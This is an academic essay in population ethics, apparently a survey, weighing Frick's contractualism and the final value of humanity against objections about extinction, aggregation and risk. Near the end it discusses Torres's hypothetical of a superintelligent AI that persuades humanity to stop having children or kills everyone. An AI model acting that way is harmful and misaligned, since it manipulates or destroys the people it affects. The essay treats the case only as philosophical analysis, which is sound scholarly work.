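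In *A good exit*, Handfield gives a purer version of Lenman's question. One human species has a population about the size of New York City's and dies out quickly. Another has a population about the size of Swindon's and lasts far longer. The same number of people live in each history, and we can pair them so that neither life in any pair is better than the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history and concludes that longevity has no intrinsic value for a species.

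Frick could agree that neither history is better when we compare them as finished wholes. His argument is about what people have reason to do from within a history, when the humanity they value already exists and they can either sustain it or let it end. Handfield accepts that conservatism of Cohen's kind differs from valuing longevity and may give us some reason to resist extinction. But if Frick replies this way, he cannot also use the argument to show that a longer human history would be better. Readers who think we should always bring about the best outcome may then wonder why we should act on the argument.

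### What would have to survive

Frick leaves open what counts as the survival of humanity. He imagines human generations that resemble mayflies, each starting from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed. The species continues, but Frick thinks "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". He also does not settle whether humanity would survive through posthuman descendants, who might differ greatly from us in body and mind.

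Finneron-Burns argues that this vagueness causes trouble for Frick's reply to Lenman. There is only one humanity, so nobody could want more instances of it. The reply makes better sense if it is about individual humans, but then we could respect the value of humans without creating any more, and humanity would die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this.

Finneron-Burns thinks that if humanity is something over and above individual people, Frick must explain how it could continue without new ones. Her own analogy suggests a reply. We can value a forest without wanting more forests, but because trees die, we must plant new ones to keep it. The forest is more than any of its trees, yet it cannot survive without trees. Frick can likewise say that we have reason to create future people because humanity needs them, and only as many as it needs. This reply does not restore premise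 1, under which each extra person would improve the world, though it leaves him without a precise answer about how many people are enough.

Other cases make it doubtful that mere biological survival is what matters. In one, a catastrophe leaves just enough people to reproduce but too few to rebuild. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life under, say, a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity has ended in all three, because she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity could be extinct while billions of people were alive, which stretches "extinct" far beyond its usual meaning. It may be clearer to say that humanity survives in the third case but has lost much of its value. As Finneron-Burns observes, Frick's remarks about flourishing fit either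 description.

The capacities that Frick lists raise the opposite problem, because beings other than humans might have them. Finneron-Burns imagines that we upload our minds to computers, or that conscious artificial intelligence continues our art and science after we are gone. If only these capacities matter, nothing of value need be lost. Derek Shiller even argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Finneron-Burns resists such conclusions by appealing to Bernard Williams's idea that our kinship with other humans can matter to us even if it does not matter from the point of view of the universe.

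The conservative part of Frick's argument gives a different answer. If we have reason to keep a valuable thing rather than swap it for a better one, then the prospect of a better replacement does not justify letting humanity end. The argument does not settle when a successor is a replacement and when it is humanity in a new form. Mogensen thinks a conservative would naturally look for mental and physical similarity to people now alive, and would not count radically alien descendants as human. If the change were gradual, it would still be hard to say where humanity stopped.

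### Weighing humanity's value against bad lives

Frick also does not say how strong the reason to sustain humanity is or what sacrifices it can require. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that this gap is a serious weakness in any view that appeals to a value in addition to the well-being of future people.

Suppose people will go on being born indefinitely, all with lives barely worth living. Those who value humanity will presumably prefer this to extinction, but will presumably prefer extinction if all the lives would be barely *not* worth living. If we turn the good lives into bad ones, one at a time, the future at some point stops being better than extinction. If only total well-being matters, that point comes when the good and bad lives exactly balance. Someone who also values humanity for its own sake should put the point later. But if it comes just one life later,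 humanity's supposedly great value amounts to the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If it comes much later, any particular point looks arbitrary.

Fanciullo considers the reply that some of these futures are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as extinction, much as we might refuse to rank Einstein's genius against Bach's. But we would then have to say where this range of futures ends, and any answer again looks arbitrary.

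As Fanciullo admits, none of this shows that humanity has no final value. That value may have a definite weight that we cannot identify, and the same difficulty affects anyone who thinks that two different things matter. Most people could not say exactly how much pleasure would justify a small loss of freedom, but they do not conclude that only pleasure matters. The simpler view gives a precise answer because it adds up well-being across people, a method that contractualists have other reasons to distrust.

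Fanciullo's starting point also does not suit Frick's view very well. If happy lives are neutral, good and bad lives do not simply cancel out, so the point where they balance has no special importance. This seems at first to make things worse for Frick, because any long future will contain some miserable people, whose misery counts against creating them, while everyone else's happiness does not count in favour of creating them. Nils Holtug has argued that the procreation asymmetry therefore favours extinction.

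Greedy neutrality helps here, as Mogensen shows. Suppose Afryea has a welfare of 5, and we could add two people, either both at 1 or one at −1 and the other at 5. The second option seems better, because one person gains much more than the other loses. By neutrality, Afryea alone is not better than the population with two people at 1. So Afryea alone cannot be better than the population with people at −1 and 5 either, which means the happy life offsets the life that is not worth living.

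However, greedy neutrality can cancel out good things too. Suppose adding Beom-seok at 1 would raise Afryea from 5 to 6. This outcome is worse than a world where both have 5, which by neutrality is not better than a world with only Afryea at 5. So adding Beom-seok does not make the world better, even though it benefits Afryea. Mogensen warns that adding future people, which is neutral, could cancel out humanity's final value in the same way, so that survival would not be better than extinction overall.

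Frick's best defence is again that his conclusion is about our reasons, not about which world is better. We could have reason to sustain humanity because of what it is, even if neither outcome is better overall. This defence preserves the argument but doesn't show how strong that reason is.

A case of Handfield's suggests caution about that strength. He imagines that a meteorite will wipe out humanity and all its works, but that we could arrange for the contents of the Uffizi Gallery to survive us for a time if one person suffered something like a hard kick in the shins. Handfield finds it very difficult to believe that saving the paintings would be worth even this. Humanity is a different case, since its survival preserves people who can value things. Still, we can agree that something has final value and think that it justifies almost no sacrifice.

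### When the reason runs out

Handfield also argues that the reasons for survival will eventually turn against it. He divides the well-being of generation *i* into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects:

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *n* is the total number of generations. Adding a generation can increase *s* for the people already alive, because their work will not end prematurely. But if the new generation's lives would be wretched, it would be impartially better not to create it. The people already alive would then have strong reasons of their own to continue the species, but a moral reason to let it end.

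Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain if humanity lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, and colonies around other stars would only postpone the problem, because the universe will slowly run out of usable energy. Eventually, every later generation would live in misery. Conservative reasons to preserve humanity do not grow stronger as this time approaches, so the reasons to prevent suffering will outweigh them.

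Frick can accept almost all of this, because he already allows that the reason to sustain humanity gives way when future lives would not be worth living. Handfield's argument applies only when conditions will never improve. Ten or twenty generations of hardship would not be enough, because later generations might flourish. Handfield therefore does not think that even severe climate change or nuclear war would clearly make extinction preferable.

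## What the two views imply for preventing existential catastrophe

Suppose a government can either treat people who are ill now or make human extinction slightly less likely. Contractualists ask who could object to each choice. The patients could object to being left untreated, but it is harder to say who could object if the government ignored the risk of extinction.

### Who can object to extinction

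Contractualists can consider people not yet born. If we build a power station that will leak radiation long after our deaths, the people it makes ill could reasonably object to what we did. Extinction is different because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it leaves no future person with the standing to reject the principle we followed. As far as future people are concerned, then, contractualism seems to allow us to disregard extinction and attend only to present needs.

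Finneron-Burns accepted this in her 2017 paper on what is wrong with human extinction. She concludes that contractualists can object only to what extinction does to people who exist, such as killing them early or distressing them with the knowledge that humanity is ending. On her view, allowing extinction would not be wrong if it did nothing of this kind to anyone against their will. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this an "equivalence view", because it makes extinction exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. Torres broadly shares the view and thinks its holders can still condemn most extinctions severely. The last generation could not comfort one another, as people in other disasters can, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

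### Why future people's claims are weak

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that even if future people have the same kind of claims on us as people now alive, most of their claims would be extremely weak. In the paper's main example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million. The research would save fifty lives in expectation. But it lowers each citizen's risk by only one in two million, so on the ex ante view each citizen's claim is far weaker than each patient's. Efforts to help people in the distant future usually also improve each person's prospects only slightly, because we can seldom predict what our actions will do thousands of years from now.

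The patients' claims are again much stronger on the ex post view. A catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, and we can be nearly certain that the research will save nobody. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints about death to reflect how little the research changes the probability of that death. The ex post view would favour the research if each citizen's risk were independent, because we could then expect about 100 deaths without the research and 50 with it.

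Some philosophers relax the ban on aggregation and let weaker claims add up if they are close enough in strength to the claims they compete with. Curran doubts that this helps. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, he must cross, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Curran infers that such risks should not count against a likely death, however many people face them. This inference seems less secure than the example, because Harry's duty concerns what one person may refuse to do for another, while a government has to choose on behalf of millions.

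Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, concludes that under a stricter ban on aggregation we should focus on the near and medium term, once we allow for the probability of actually helping. Moreno considers the argument that such a ban favours the future because nearly everyone who will ever live may be yet to be born, so the person who could gain most from our help is probably among them. Moreno also rejects the idea that all generations could agree in advance to help the greatest number. People might accept such a rule if they didn't know where a disaster would strike, but those now alive know that they would lose by it.

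Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, illustrates a further difficulty about extinction with a bequest of a million dollars for medical treatment. The money could save one person's life now, or endow a foundation that would treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. Anyone who rejects aggregation will save the life. Ensuring humanity's survival may resemble endowing the foundation, because even if being created benefits a person, that benefit is plausibly smaller than escaping extreme poverty. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists should argue against anti-aggregative views instead of trying to accommodate them.

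These arguments can also count against contractualism. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million residents of a city. We can either protect the city, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or cure one dying patient elsewhere. Contractualism seems to favour the patient, which would be an alarming rule for any government. Curran replies that a large programme of precautions against many disasters will probably save lives at some point, even if no single project is likely to. But this reply depends on the ex post view. A programme that covers many cities makes no single resident much safer, so Frick would have to defend it on grounds outside contractualism.

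### The claims of people now alive

Extinction in the near future would kill existing people, who certainly have grounds for complaint. *If contractualism, then AMF*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, weighs their claims against those of people at risk of malaria, for whom the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) provides bednets. The argument assumes the ex ante view and follows the pattern of Frick's verdict in Miners. Rethink Priorities thinks the global poor usually have the stronger claims, because work against extinction lowers each person's risk only very slightly.

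Two hypothetical measures with the same cost show what this reasoning implies. The last row of the table describes a much more effective version of measure A.

| | People protected | Reduction in each person's risk of death | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Measure B | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Stronger A | 8 billion | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

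The ex ante view favors B over A, because B reduces each beneficiary's risk by 2,000 times as much. It favors the stronger version of A over B, because that version reduces each person's risk by one percentage point, five times as much as B does. The verdict changes when A's reduction passes 1 in 500. Just below that point, the ex ante view still favors B, even though A would prevent almost 16 million deaths in expectation and B would prevent two.

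Frick would presumably choose A in every version. He already accepts that a large enough loss of life can outweigh the strongest individual claim, and 8,000 expected deaths against two is a much greater imbalance than twenty against one in the mining case. Heikkinen notes that a pluralist like Frick can favour a present benefit only if the long-term alternative is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. Longtermists will say that it usually is, because they count people who will exist only if humanity survives. If Frick is right that additional happy lives are neutral, concern for well-being gives us reason to protect the eight billion people now alive but not to bring trillions more into existence.

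Readers of the malaria argument raised objections that apply to the ex ante view more widely. A donation for bednets could help any of a great many people, so each has only a small chance of benefiting. The ex ante view might therefore tell us to help needy people we know, even if our money would do far less good. It also seems to discourage finding out who needs help most. Suppose we are certain to help one person and then consider helping one of two others instead. If all three now have an equal chance of being helped, the first person's chance falls by 67 percentage points and each of the others' rises by 33. The first person therefore has the strongest complaint, which is against our looking into who needs help most. These are serious objections to using the ex ante view as a complete guide to giving, though Frick does not recommend using it that way.

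Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk would win if the danger to people now alive, and our ability to reduce it, were large enough. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. If this meant a 25 per cent risk of death for everyone now alive, a programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would cut each person's risk by 1 in 400, which beats measure B. But the respondents had come to a meeting about existential risk and agreed to share their answers, so they were probably more worried than other experts. Disempowerment also need not kill anyone, and one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the same programme would cut each person's risk by only 1 in 1,000, and B would win. Someone now alive who dies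 in an extinction in 2090 may also lose far fewer years of life than a child who dies of malaria now.

### A gamble with everyone's life

Frick's concern for well-being can correct the ex ante view when that view neglects a large number of expected deaths, but it does not fix the view's failure to account for how the risks to different people are connected.

In Mass Vaccination, Vaccine 2 gives each of a million children an independent 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Suppose instead that it will either work for all the children or fail for all of them, with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. No child's prospects have changed, so the ex ante view still ranks it above the vaccine that leaves every child with one paralysed leg. But instead of expecting about 1,000 deaths, we now face a 1 in 1,000 chance that every child will die. If the patients are everyone alive, the ex ante view implies that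 we should risk human extinction to spare each person a paralysed leg. On Rüger's values for a healthy life, a paralysed leg and death, any risk of extinction below 20 per cent would be acceptable.

The ex post view does worse. It rejects the vaccine when the failures are independent. When they are connected, Curran's method reduces each complaint about death to a thousandth of its strength, so the complaint about a paralysed leg is stronger. The ex post view would therefore forbid a vaccine that would kill about eight million people but leave humanity safe, and allow one that might kill everybody. Concern for the well-being of people now alive doesn't distinguish the two vaccines either, since the expected number of deaths is eight million in both cases.

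Whether the vaccine's failures are independent or connected makes some difference to each person's prospects, because people care about those who will outlive them. If the vaccine fails for everyone, each person loses not only their own life but also the hope that their children will live or that others will continue their work. Torres reports Samuel Scheffler's view that knowing extinction was imminent would detach many people from much of what gives their lives value. This gives people a personal reason to prefer independent failures. But they also have a reason to prefer connected ones. If the failures are independent, someone with a hundred close friends and relatives has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one of them, whereas if the failures are connected and the vaccine works, nobody is bereaved. On Rüger's figures, concern for posterity would make people choose the paralysed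 leg only if losing those who would have outlived them were 199 times as bad for each person as their own death.

### Joining the two papers

The final value of humanity gives us a reason against the gamble that does not depend on anyone's prospects. Our reason to sustain humanity counts against a vaccine that might kill everyone, but hardly at all against one that would certainly leave more than 99 per cent of people alive. Frick's 2015 paper is compatible with such a reason, since humanity's final value could count alongside individual claims and concern for people's well-being.

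This combination is a reconstruction from the two papers and we should not attribute it to Frick, but its parts fit together well. A reason to sustain humanity is not anybody's complaint, so it does not require people who will never exist to have standing, and it does not involve adding up benefits across people. Curran's argument does not apply to it either, because that argument is about reasons to benefit others. Heikkinen mentions a similar possibility, that a duty to preserve humanity's cultural achievements might support a long-term priority even if the usual argument from the value of outcomes failed. Rüger's charge that Frick's pluralism is ad hoc also has less force here, because Frick defends humanity's final value on separate grounds and not to rescue a theory of risk.

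The combination leaves open how much the reason weighs. Suppose measure A reduces everyone's risk of death by making extinction less likely. We would have an additional reason to choose it, but if that reason shrinks in proportion to the probability, a one-in-a-million reduction might add almost nothing. If it doesn't shrink, we might have to give up anything with the slightest chance of ending humanity. Moreno discusses a comparison of Parfit's that raises the same problem. Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. With eight billion people alive, killing the last 1 per cent means 80 million more deaths and the end of humanity. Frick can explain why more is lost than 80 million lives, but he can't say whether this loss is worse than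 the first 7.9 billion deaths.

Frick's reason to sustain humanity does not grow with the number of future lives. Curran cites a conservative estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill of 100 trillion people to come, and a figure of at least a quadrillion that they consider more reasonable. The difference matters enormously to longtermists, but Frick's reason is equally strong in either case. It could justify precautions against serious dangers without implying that the far future should usually decide what we do.

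### Successors and survivors

Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the AI uses only good arguments and no coercion, nobody has much of a complaint, and any objection has to rest on humanity's final value. If the AI kills everyone, all its victims have complaints, but it is less clear that humanity has ended. Torres points out that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the AI. Greaves and MacAskill count even non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. On these definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Frick leaves open whether posthuman descendants would count, so the final-value objection might not apply. The contractualist objection would still apply,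 because people can object to being killed whatever comes after them.

Other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny, would leave human beings alive. An argument for humanity's survival does not clearly give us reason to prevent these, although Frick's remarks about flourishing might extend it. Contractualism seems better suited to them, because the victims would exist. Rethink Priorities accepts that one person might have a stronger claim to have their risk of fifty years of torture cut from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent than another has to have their risk of dying now cut from 20 to 10 per cent. Heikkinen suggests that longtermists who want to respect limits on aggregation might concentrate on preventing the worst futures, but warns that the ex ante view may still give each future victim only a weak claim. Contractualism also faces the non-identity problem here. A tyranny that lasted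 for centuries would affect who met whom and which children they had, so most of its later subjects would never have been born without it. If their lives were still worth living, they could hardly complain that we had made them worse off by failing to prevent it.
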